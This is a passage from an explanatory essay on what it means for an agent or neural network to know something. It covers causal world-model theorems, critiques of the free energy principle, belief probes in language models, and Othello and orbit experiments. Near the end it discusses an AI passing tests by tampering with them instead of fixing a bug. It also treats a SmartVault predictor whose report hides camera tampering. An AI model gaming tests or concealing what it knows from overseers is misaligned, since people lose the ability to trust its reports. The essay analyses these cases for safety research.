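The theorem covers new goals in the same environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier studied agents that keep the same goal while the environment changes. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients, and has to work out how it affects their diseases and symptoms.

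Richens and Everitt represent the environment as a causal model, showing which variables influence which others and how strongly. They prove that if an agent makes the best decision after every change of a certain kind, its policy determines the causal model of everything that affects its success. The changes include setting a variable to a fixed value, shifting it, and choosing between such changes at random.

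Another step in the proof is to vary the odds of one change against another until the agent's best decision switches. The odds at that point show how strong the causal influences are. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may leave out weak influences.

This result requires an agent that can handle a very large set of changes, and it holds for almost all environments except some finely balanced ones. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its success. That fits diagnosis better than a robot moving through a building, although Richens and Everitt expect they could drop the assumption.

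Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a lamp above the door always lights up when the door unlocks. As long as the building stays the same, the robot can be perfect at every goal knowing only how its actions affect the lamp and the lock together. If someone removes the bulb, the robot also needs to know whether the lamp controls the lock or the lock controls the lamp.

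### Does the agent have the model?

Richens and colleagues call learning a competent policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model, because one can calculate the model from the policy. They say their theorem does not show how the agent uses the model, for instance to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

They are right to be cautious, because we can use a system's answers to calculate many things that nothing inside it represents. For example, a device might square any number it receives and light up if the result is above 2. We could find the square root of 2 to many decimal places by trying 1.4, 1.5, 1.41, 1.42 and so on, but the device contains a multiplier and a comparison with 2, and no state that stands for the square root. The robot's case is a little different, because the square root of 2 is the same everywhere, whereas a robot whose choices fit this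 particular door must carry information about the door.

The robot could still store that information as a list of ten answers, one for each query about the door, with "wait" for *k* up to 6 and "push" from 7 on. An investigator could recover the figure of 0.7 from this list. On a consumer-based definition, though, each answer has a much narrower content, such as that more than six openings are likelier than six or fewer. The robot could know each of these facts without having any state that means "this door opens on 70% of pushes".

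The number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth, so listing an answer for each one becomes impractical. As in Wentworth's argument, an agent of limited size that is good at all of them almost certainly calculates its answers from a shared state. The theorem itself doesn't establish that such a state exists, because it uses too few goals.

As with Block's lookup table, an investigator can settle the matter by changing one internal state and seeing how many choices change with it. If the robot uses a single state for all its choices about the door, changing that state from 0.7 to 0.4 should make it switch at *k* = 4 instead of 7 and take detours it used to avoid.

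Richens and colleagues warn that tests like this risk circular reasoning. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often count something as a world model only if the network's behavior changes consistently when they alter it. Richens and colleagues think this amounts to assuming that the agent performs well under interventions, which already implies a causal world model by Richens and Everitt's theorem.

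The warning applies to anyone who assumes consistent behavior. It applies much less to someone who changes the state and measures what happens, because the robot's choices might not have changed together. If they do, the investigator has learned something they could not have learned from the queries alone.

The queries can also miss an accurate world model if the agent plans so badly with it that its choices don't reflect it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that examining the agent's internal activity might succeed where their algorithm fails in this way. But by the general form, a model that doesn't help the agent reach its goals isn't knowledge relative to them, however accurate it is.

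## Self-maintaining systems and the free energy principle

An investigator has to know an agent's goals to recover its world model from its choices. The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, would supply a goal that nobody has to assign. Anything that lasts has to stay within a limited range of states, so we can describe it as acting to stay there. Friston argues that we can then also describe it as inferring the state of its surroundings. If he is right, a bacterium has a goal and a model of its surroundings just because it persists.

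### From persistence to inference

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, reconstruct the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. **A steady state.** The system and its surroundings follow fixed laws but also undergo random disturbances. Eventually each combination of states has a fixed probability *p*, although energy may keep flowing through the system, as it does through a living cell. The surprise of a state is −ln *p*, so rare states are very surprising. The disturbances keep scattering the system, so part of its motion must carry it back toward less surprising states. The rest, known as solenoidal flow, circulates among equally surprising ones.
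2. **A boundary.** We divide everything into external, sensory, active and internal states. In a cell, the sensory and active states might belong to the membrane. Together they form a Markov blanket if, once we know them, the internal states tell us nothing more about the external ones.
3. **A correspondence.** For each state of the blanket, there is a most likely internal state and a most likely external state. If a smooth function connects the two, we can treat the internal state as standing for a probability distribution over external states.
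4. **Motion that reduces free energy.** On average, the internal and active states move as they would if the system were estimating the external states from the evidence and acting on its estimates.

### Calculating free energy

Let *y* be the external state, *b* the state of the blanket, and *q* the distribution over *y* that the internal state stands for. The free energy is

F = −ln *p*(*b*) + D(*q*(*y*) ‖ *p*(*y*|*b*)).

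The first part is the surprise of the blanket state. The second, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *q* is from the distribution an ideal reasoner would infer from *b*. D is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) warns that this quantity isn't the free energy of physics.

Suppose an animal lives in a pond. Let *b* be how many degrees its skin is above 20 °C, and *y* the same for the water around it. In the long run, *b* has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. For a given *b*, the water is on average *b*/2 degrees above 20 °C, with variance 1/2. If *q* is a normal distribution with mean *m* and the same variance of 1/2, then

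F = ½ ln(4π) + *b*²/4 + (*m* − *b*/2)².

| Skin | Estimate of the water | Surprise | Mismatch | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 °C | 20 °C | 2.27 | 1.00 | 3.27 |
| 22 °C | 21 °C | 2.27 | 0 | 2.27 |
| 20 °C | 20 °C | 1.27 | 0 | 1.27 |

Between the first two rows, the animal corrects its estimate, which removes the mismatch. It then swims somewhere cooler, which lowers the surprise. Active inference is the theory that perception and action both work by reducing free energy.

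### What the different versions claim

Friston's *Life as we know it* (2013) claims that the internal states themselves encode correct beliefs about the outside. In the example, any internal state of the animal would represent the correct distribution over water temperatures. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) shows that Friston's paper doesn't prove this.

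In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston associates the beliefs with the *most likely* internal state for a given state of the blanket, which may differ from the actual internal state. He also defines the blanket by probabilities, as in step 2, whereas the 2013 version defined it by which states directly influence which others.

*Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes* (2021), by Lancelot Da Costa, Friston and others, has a more limited aim. According to Pearson's *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026), it assumes that a system in a steady state has already been divided into parts with a Markov blanket, then derives the description in terms of inference. This leaves open whether a given organism has a Markov blanket. In another 2021 paper, Friston, Da Costa and Thomas Parr say that the interpretation as inference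 holds only on average, as when neuroscientists average a brain's responses to many repetitions of a stimulus.

### The technical objections

Internal and external states can remain dependent given the state of the blanket, even if they influence each other only through it. Biehl and colleagues show this with a system of four variables, one each for the internal, external, sensory and active states. The external variable has no direct effect on the internal or active ones, and the internal variable has none on the external or sensory ones. Yet for fixed sensory and active states, the internal and external variables have a correlation of about 0.15. This is because influences travel around the loop over time, and the present state of the blanket doesn't contain all the information that has passed through it.

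They also find a mistake in Friston's 2013 argument that the beliefs are correct. Friston argues that the mismatch doesn't change as the internal and active states change, so it must have reached its minimum of zero. But it could be constant at some other value. Suppose the animal's estimate of the water temperature is always 5 degrees higher than the evidence supports. The mismatch is then 25 whatever the temperature of its skin, so it doesn't affect which movements reduce free energy, and the animal would move the same way if its estimates were right. Biehl and colleagues prove that the mismatch can be arbitrarily large.

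The later versions avoid this objection by using the most likely internal state, and Biehl and colleagues accept that their critique doesn't apply to these versions. But the most likely internal state depends only on the blanket, so it can't carry more information about the water than the animal's skin does. So it is unclear why we should say that the animal's insides, rather than its skin, encode the belief.

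Aguilera and colleagues examine systems with weak, linear interactions, which they consider the simplest possible test. They find that an exact Markov blanket usually requires special combinations of values. Step 4 also requires that no solenoidal flow connect the two sides of the blanket. In these systems, this means that the organism and its environment must affect each other symmetrically. Living things seldom meet this condition, because they take in some things and expel others.

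They also object that step 4 confuses the average rate of change with the rate at which the average changes. They describe a two-variable system that spirals toward a resting point, even though its average motion for a given blanket state suggests that it is moving away.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, agree that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves, but reply that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret surprise and free energy, particularly where each reaches its minimum. One could also reply that the principle is only about averages. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that organisms maximize their evolutionary fitness on average, which tells us little about what any one organism will do. An investigator usually wants to know what a system knows on a particular occasion, and an average over many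 possible histories doesn't provide that.

### Looking for a blanket in a simulation

Critics have also argued that flames and organisms don't have Markov blankets, because their boundaries move and they exchange matter with their surroundings. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) replies that many of these criticisms apply only to "static" blankets, the focus of earlier work.

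Pearson tests a moving boundary in a simulation of two chemicals that react and diffuse. The chemicals form spots that grow, divide, compete for one of the two and die. Pearson redraws every spot's boundary in each frame, then compares the average concentration of the other chemical inside the spot with that in a ring just outside. If the boundary is a Markov blanket, the inside and the ring should share no information once we know the state of the boundary.

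| What we already know | Information shared by inside and outside |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 nats |
| Net flow of both chemicals across the boundary | 0.130 nats |
| Concentrations of both chemicals at the boundary | 0.061 nats |

(A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Knowing the flow makes the inside and outside *more* informative about each other, because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides. Knowing the concentrations at the boundary helps only a little.

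A band of the surrounding fluid about as wide as a spot's radius does separate the inside from everything beyond it. But as Pearson points out, the same would be true in any field with short-range interactions, so it isn't evidence of inference. Other variables might also work, since Pearson's test uses only simple averages. Still, the result shows that an organism's visible edge may not be its Markov blanket.

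### Stones and pendulums

*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) identifies the principle's generality as the main target of criticism. A stone in the animal's pond shows why. Let *x*, *b* and *y* be the temperatures of the stone's core, its surface and the nearby water, all in degrees above 20 °C. Heat passes between neighbors at equal rates, and the rest of the pond pulls the nearby water back toward 20 °C:

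*x*′ = *b* − *x*, *b*′ = (*x* − *b*) + (*y* − *b*), *y*′ = (*b* − *y*) − *y*.

If we add random disturbances of the right size, equally strong for all three, then *b* and *y* have the same distribution as in the animal's case. The surface is a perfect Markov blanket. When the surface is at 22 °C, the core is on average at 22 °C and the water at 21 °C. Halving the core's excess over 20 °C therefore gives the best estimate of the water's excess, and the core "believes" that the water is at 21 °C. A stone can easily have the symmetry that Aguilera and colleagues find so unlikely in organisms.

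A defender could exclude the stone by requiring a constant flow of energy, as in living things, but would have to justify this requirement separately because the four steps don't depend on such a flow. The requirement also wouldn't exclude two pendulum clocks that hang from the same beam and synchronize. The clocks use energy and affect each other through the beam, so an observer might treat the beam as a blanket and each clock as a model of the other.

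### A modeler's tool or a thing in the world

A variable's Markov blanket is the set of other variables needed to predict it as well as possible. The concept comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on networks of variables. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argue that researchers working on the free energy principle mistake this modeling tool for a real boundary. In Pearson's summary, these researchers confuse a statistical blanket, which can be read off a probability distribution, with one that also limits how influences flow.

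Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, raise a similar concern about models by constructing one for the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine's speed steady:

1. They treat the governor as an agent that senses the angle ψ of its arms and acts by adjusting the steam valve.
2. They give it a model in which the angle reflects a hidden state plus noise, and the hidden state returns to a set angle ψ₀ at a rate α.
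3. They write down the free energy. If the estimate μ of the hidden state is steady, this is, apart from a constant,

   F = ½[π₁(ψ − μ)² + π₂α²(μ − ψ₀)²],

   where π₁ and π₂ are larger the less noise the model assumes.
4. They make α very large. Any estimate other than ψ₀ then adds enormously to the free energy, so μ settles at ψ₀.
5. Only action can now reduce the free energy, and it does so in proportion to ψ − ψ₀. With suitable constants, this is the equation that engineers already use for the engine near its set speed.

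Suppose the set angle is 44° and the engine is running fast enough to raise the arms to 60°. On this account, the governor "expects" 44° and closes the valve until the angle matches. But its estimate stays at 44° whatever the arms do, so it is a target described as a belief. The arms' angle tracks the engine's speed, but the account treats that angle as evidence rather than as the belief.

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg say it would be a mistake to look for this model inside the governor, because the noise and the large α are part of the observer's description. They add that we could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. In their view, active inference is a useful mathematical language for describing systems, but describing a system this way doesn't show that it has an internal model.

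*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), a reply to Bruineberg's later paper, agrees that the governor only *is* a model, from an observer's point of view. But it argues that a brain that makes predictions and corrects their errors can *have* a model, and that we are justified in saying so if this leads to new, testable predictions. This standard is reasonable, but meeting it would take evidence from experiments on brains, which the free energy principle alone couldn't provide.

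### Does persistence supply a goal?

According to the principle, a system does well when it is in unsurprising states, and a state is unsurprising if the system is often in it. This is a poor standard of success. If a thermostat's strip warps and the room settles at 18 °C instead of 20 °C, 18 °C becomes the least surprising temperature, so the thermostat counts as doing well. A system can be in a surprising state occasionally, but not most of the time, because the states it is usually in are unsurprising by definition.

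Researchers who use active inference often avoid this by specifying which states the system should expect, such as those that keep an organism alive. Staying alive is a real goal because an organism can fail at it. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the good set might consist of all the states in which a system still exists. But someone then has to specify what counts as existing and for how long, since every organism eventually dies and is in a steady state only for a limited period. Persistence is therefore one goal that an investigator can choose, and it has much the same advantages and drawbacks as using survival to measure semantic information.

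### Could the model be wrong?

A state can be knowledge only if it could have been false. The beliefs that the principle attributes to a system can be false on a single occasion. If the stone's surface is at 22 °C but its core happens to be at 24 °C, the core "believes" that the water is at 22 °C, when it is probably closer to 21 °C. But these beliefs can't be wrong in general, because we chose the correspondence between core and water temperatures that makes them right on average. If we move the stone to a different pond and wait for a new steady state, each core temperature will stand for whatever water temperature now goes with it. By contrast, selection determined what a vervet monkey's eagle call means, so the call could be false most of the time.

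An investigator can allow for lasting error by keeping the old correspondence after the surroundings change. Virgo and colleagues' framework permits this because an observer can interpret an agent as having beliefs about an environment other than the one it is in. An animal in a new pond could then be wrong about the water for the rest of its life.

We can also check whether anything depends on the belief. Scrambling the stone's core temperature within its usual range won't change how long the stone lasts, but scrambling the state that an animal uses to decide when to leave dangerously warm water may well kill the animal. The free energy principle can describe both states as beliefs about the water, even though only the animal's state affects whether it survives.

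## Systems that predict but pursue no goal

Suppose someone takes the wheels off the delivery robot, leaves it at the junction and connects its memory bit M to a printer. Whenever a parcel arrives, the robot prints "left" or "right". The sensor still sets M correctly 90% of the time, so the robot seems to know as much about the recipient as before. But it no longer delivers anything, so it has no obvious goal that M could help it reach.

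We could deny that the robot knows anything, count accurate prediction as its goal, treat whoever reads the printout as the consumer, or look for a consumer inside the robot.

The general form requires a goal and a choice of actions, so on a strict reading the robot lacks the knowledge while its wheels are off. But if someone puts the wheels back on, the robot will deliver 90% of its parcels straight away, without having learned anything new. The strict reading therefore implies that the robot gained the knowledge by having its wheels reattached. Judging machines this way also gives us no warning of what one could do once someone connects it to something else.

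Counting accurate prediction as the goal fits a reader's suggestion to Flint that knowledge is information that "pays rent" in anticipated experiences. Flint agreed, but asked how he could check for this in his vacuum cleaner if he didn't trust its answers. For the printing robot, we can treat printing as the action and a correct printout as success. Scrambling M then lowers the success rate from 90% to 50%, as it did for deliveries.

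The same test works for forecasts that give probabilities. Suppose the robot prints a 90% probability for the side that M indicates, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the side where the recipient turns out to be. Its average score is

0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.47,

and with M scrambled it is

0.5 log₂ 0.9 + 0.5 log₂ 0.1 ≈ −1.74.

A robot that always printed 50% would score −1. The scrambled robot does worse because it still prints probabilities far from 50%. Developers usually use essentially this score to train language models to predict text.

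But under this response, recorders can again count as having knowledge. If a camera has a screen, and the goal is for the picture to match the room, then the camera's stored image is knowledge of the room. We can exclude the camera by requiring the system to forecast something it hasn't sensed yet. The printing robot is then a borderline case, because it senses the recipient's location shortly before it prints.

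If a courier reads the printout and carries the parcel that way, the consumer is outside the robot, and M is knowledge relative to the courier's goal. This account works well while someone is using the forecasts, but it implies that M stops being knowledge when the courier goes home. It also implies that a state that never affects the printout can't be knowledge, because the courier sees only the printout.

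The consumer could also be the circuit that reads M and selects which word to print. Judging that circuit's success still requires a standard, and the natural one is accurate printing, so the internal consumer adds little for this robot. An internal consumer matters more in a system with many stages, where a middle stage can have its own function.

### A language model that only predicts text

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe how a language model predicts the next word. The model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, then transforms these lists in a long series of layers. Each layer moves information from earlier words to later ones. The prediction depends only on the last word's list at the final layer, so any relevant information from earlier words has to reach that list. After "New Orleans is in", a good model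 gives "Louisiana" a high probability. Training compares each prediction with the word that came next and slightly adjusts the model to make that word more probable.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan denies that a bare language model really knows anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system achieves it. Evolution favored people who had more descendants, and people track the truth about some things because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce. A language model might likewise track the truth because it helps to predict text. This is a good reply to Shanahan's argument, but it shows only that such a model could have knowledge.

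If we treat accurate prediction as the goal, a state that matches the fact that New Orleans is in Louisiana is useful because most texts agree with it. But training scores the model on what people wrote, whether or not it is true. If a character in a novel thinks New Orleans is in Texas, the best prediction of her next remark may be false. A state that tracks what the writer is likely to say helps with both kinds of text. So relative to the goal of prediction, we can be more confident that a model knows about writers than that it knows about the world they describe.

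Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion about content. They call next-word prediction a model's "proximate function" and argue that success at it is measured within language, so it doesn't by itself make the model's states about the world. They don't object to learning from text, since people can think about enriched uranium just from hearing about it, and a language model can be part of the same chain of communication. They also argue that richer data wouldn't solve the problem, because a model that learned to predict complete recordings of what millions of people saw, heard and did would still only be predicting recordings.

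Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model needs a function whose success depends on how things are in the world. Training on human ratings may supply one, and so may the prompt. In an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, prompts listed some color names with their numerical codes, and the language model GPT-3 then did well at giving codes for other colors, a task in which success depends on the color. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a function acquired this way lasts only as long as the prompt, and they don't claim that language models know anything. Under the action-guidance definition, the person who writes the prompt has set a goal.

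A text predictor may also learn much of what an agent needs before it has any such goal. Zhu notes that text describes many actions and their consequences, so training on it can teach several kinds of prediction. For example, a model has to predict a result to continue "She turned the key, and the door", and an action to continue "She wanted to get in, so she". This doesn't conflict with the theorem that agents that look one step ahead need no world model, because the theorem concerns choices of action, while a predictor gives probabilities.

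### Criteria for belief in language models

Someone who suspects that a model's internal state is a belief needs a way to check. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, which a state can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The state is mostly right on questions where we know the answer and expect the model to know it.
- **Coherence.** The model doesn't represent both a sentence and its negation as true, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
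- **Uniformity.** The model represents truth in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on the state, in a way appropriate for a belief, to determine its output.

Earlier work by Herrmann and Levinstein shows why accuracy isn't enough. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes, small separate networks that read a model's internal activity, to tell true sentences from false ones, using only sentences without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Many other properties would too, such as being easy to verify online.

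An investigator has to alter the state to test whether the system uses it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for directions in a model's activity that separate true statements from false ones. They then asked the model whether a statement was true, pushed its activity from the "true" side to the "false" side, and measured how the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" changed. Herrmann and Levinstein give an example of a test that goes beyond direct questions. A model should recommend an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If investigators push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood and it starts to recommend a newspaper, that is evidence it was using the representation.

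They admit that use is hard to test in general, because nobody understands a model's overall algorithm. True beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, so we can't say what a belief should make the model do without knowing what the model uses it for. This is again the problem of separating goals from knowledge.

Accuracy and use correspond roughly to the match and the dependence in the general form. Coherence and uniformity are additional criteria. Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity partly for a practical reason, which is that investigators need to know where to look. Requiring uniformity would be a mistake for safety purposes, because a model that stored its knowledge of chemistry and its knowledge of people in completely different ways could still act on both.

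### Changing the board inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8-by-8 board. The game is a good test case because a list of the moves so far determines what is on every square. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves from such lists. The network never received a picture of the board, but probes could read the board from its activity. They then altered that activity so that it stood for a different board, and the network's predictions shifted toward moves that were legal on the altered board. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a simpler probe works if it classifies pieces by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, instead of as black or white.

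These interventions matter for the definition because they show that the network's later layers use the board state, which correlation alone would not show. The forecasts also get worse when that state doesn't match the real board. Judged by its role in accurate prediction, the state is therefore a good candidate for knowledge of the board.

A later experiment suggests that this knowledge may be narrower than it looks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks that predict Othello moves also rely on the board when they learn something new. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network a little further on 100 examples, and repeated this 100 times with new labels. If a network relies on the board, it should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and its labels for different boards should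 vary independently.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict moves in a board game, and its top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time. Yet on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), it scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that had never learned to predict moves scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed.

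Vafa and colleagues also trained a network to output the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but its board still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. So the network seems to have learned mainly what it needed to know about the board to predict moves.

The networks may still have learned other things about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to identify which color had more pieces, one that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that hadn't. Their results are also consistent with the earlier interventions, because a network can use its board state to predict moves without relying on it when learning an arbitrary new task from 100 examples.

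### Predicting orbits without Newton

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. It did this almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.)

They then gave the network the true gravitational force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system and trained it to fill in the rest, which it did badly. In a larger test, they had it predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search found a different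 formula for each of five samples, and none was close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

One could object that the test was unfair because a network can predict a planet's positions without inferring its mass. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but a small planet's orbit around a heavy sun hardly does. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true force values from every test system in the training data. Within one system only the distance changes, so a network that used Newton's law could have calculated the other forces from those values. They also tried pairs of bodies with more similar masses and got nearly the same result.

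The experiment is good evidence that the network didn't acquire Newtonian mechanics in a form it could apply to a new task. It is weaker evidence about how the network predicted orbits, because Vafa and colleagues tested what it learned from new examples and didn't alter the states that produced its original forecasts.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suggest what such a network might be doing instead. They traced part of the failure to the way the original network received positions. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other but did so only roughly. They gave new networks exact coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. The table shows how well simple probes could read two kinds of quantity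 from the networks' activity, again measured by R².

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given only two past positions can work out the planet's velocity, but it has to add the effect of gravity to predict the next position. A network given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The networks given more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so aiming for accuracy alone would favor Kepler's method.

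Liu and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction isn't enough for a genuine world model, which has to capture the laws that produce the data. The action-guidance definition of knowledge doesn't require capturing those laws. The shape of an orbit is a fact too, and a network that uses it to forecast a planet's positions could know the shape without knowing the force that produces it. The difference would matter for predicting what happens when a rocket pushes the planet off its ellipse.

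But probes show only that a network contains the information. To test whether the network uses it, an investigator could change the state that encodes the length of the ellipse and see whether the predicted orbit gets longer.

### After training to act with tools

Herrmann and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that language models don't plan for the long term and have no robust ways to affect the world. They were describing systems that output probabilities of words. Developers now train many language models further, by reinforcement learning, to complete tasks by using tools such as web browsers and running programs. Herrmann and Levinstein's description doesn't fit a model that can edit a program, run it and respond to the result.

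Suppose a model has an internal state that tracks which file contains a bug. Before the further training, the model reads a record of a programmer's work and predicts which file she will open next. The state helps because programmers often open the buggy file. But if the record shows that she suspects the wrong file, the model does better by predicting that she will open that one. After the further training, the model has to fix the bug itself, so it does better by opening the buggy file, whatever anyone suspects. If investigators then scramble the state, the model should edit the wrong files and fix fewer bugs.

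So this training removes the difficulty that prompted the four responses. The model selects actions that have consequences beyond the text, and a task provides a standard of success. We no longer have to treat a forecast as an action or wait for a user to act on it. Where the reward depends on whether a program works, the model can also succeed without matching what somebody wrote.

It is still unclear which goal to use. If the model gets its reward when a set of tests passes, it can succeed by fixing the bug or by tampering with the tests. A state that tracks how the tests work may be knowledge relative to the reward but contribute nothing to fixing the bug. The model may also retain many states from its original training that none of its new tasks require. To judge those states, an investigator has to use the original goal of prediction or find a task that depends on them.

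### The vault

In the SmartVault, the predictor forecasts camera footage and a separate search picks the actions. Suppose a plan slides a painted screen in front of the camera and then removes the diamond. The predictor might have a screen state, which tracks whether anything covers the camera, and a diamond state, which tracks where the diamond is. It might also have an unread state, which happens to correlate with the floor's temperature but is not used by any later stage. Whether these states count as knowledge on this plan depends on the response.

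| Response | Screen state | Diamond state | Unread state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny knowledge without a goal | No | No | No |
| Accurate forecasts as the goal | Yes | No, while the screen is up | No |
| The search as the consumer | Yes, if the goal is highly rated footage | No, while the screen is up | No |
| Later stages as the consumer | Yes | Yes, if a stage uses it to keep track of the diamond | No |

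Every response except denial allows the screen state to count as knowledge, even if the reporter answers that nothing is covering the camera. An investigator can test whether the forecast depends on that state by changing it to "no screen" and running the predictor again. If the forecast changes from a shining diamond to an empty pedestal, it depended on the state. The definition can therefore cover a fact that shapes the forecast but is missing from the report.

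The investigator has to find the state first, though, and the definition gives no guidance on where to look. The state also may not mean what the investigator hopes. A painted screen and a looped recording could produce the same footage. If the predictor treats them alike, as the Othello network tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves, the state may mean only that the picture won't change, which wouldn't distinguish tampering from a quiet night in the vault. Training the predictor to also forecast footage from a second camera, or from after the screen falls over, would help because it would then need to distinguish these cases.

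The diamond state is harder to judge because it affects neither the forecast nor the report while the screen is up. But on other plans the predictor needs it to forecast what an uncovered camera will show. The general form compares average scores over the situations that matter, so the diamond state can qualify if we include those plans. We can also justify the verdict for this plan alone by treating a later stage as the consumer. Suppose one stage computes the diamond's position at each moment from its position the moment before. Training preserved that stage because it improved forecasts on other plans, so it has the function of tracking the diamond, and it may keep doing so while the screen hides the diamond.

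Changing the screen state can reveal this too. If the forecast then shows an empty pedestal, the predictor either kept track of the diamond or inferred that it was gone when making the forecast. If it shows a diamond, the predictor may have stopped tracking it as soon as the screen went up. Nothing in its training would have penalized that, just as nothing penalized the orbit network for ignoring a planet's mass. In that case, no reporter could locate the diamond by translating the predictor's states, and it would have to infer the location from the plan itself.

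The unread state doesn't affect the forecast for any plan. Like the unused map, it can count as knowledge only relative to someone or something that could use it, such as the investigator or a reporter that learns to read the state and so becomes its consumer. Until something reads it, the state can't influence what the vault does. But further training could connect it to how the vault chooses actions, so an investigator who finds such a state should test it again after each round of training.
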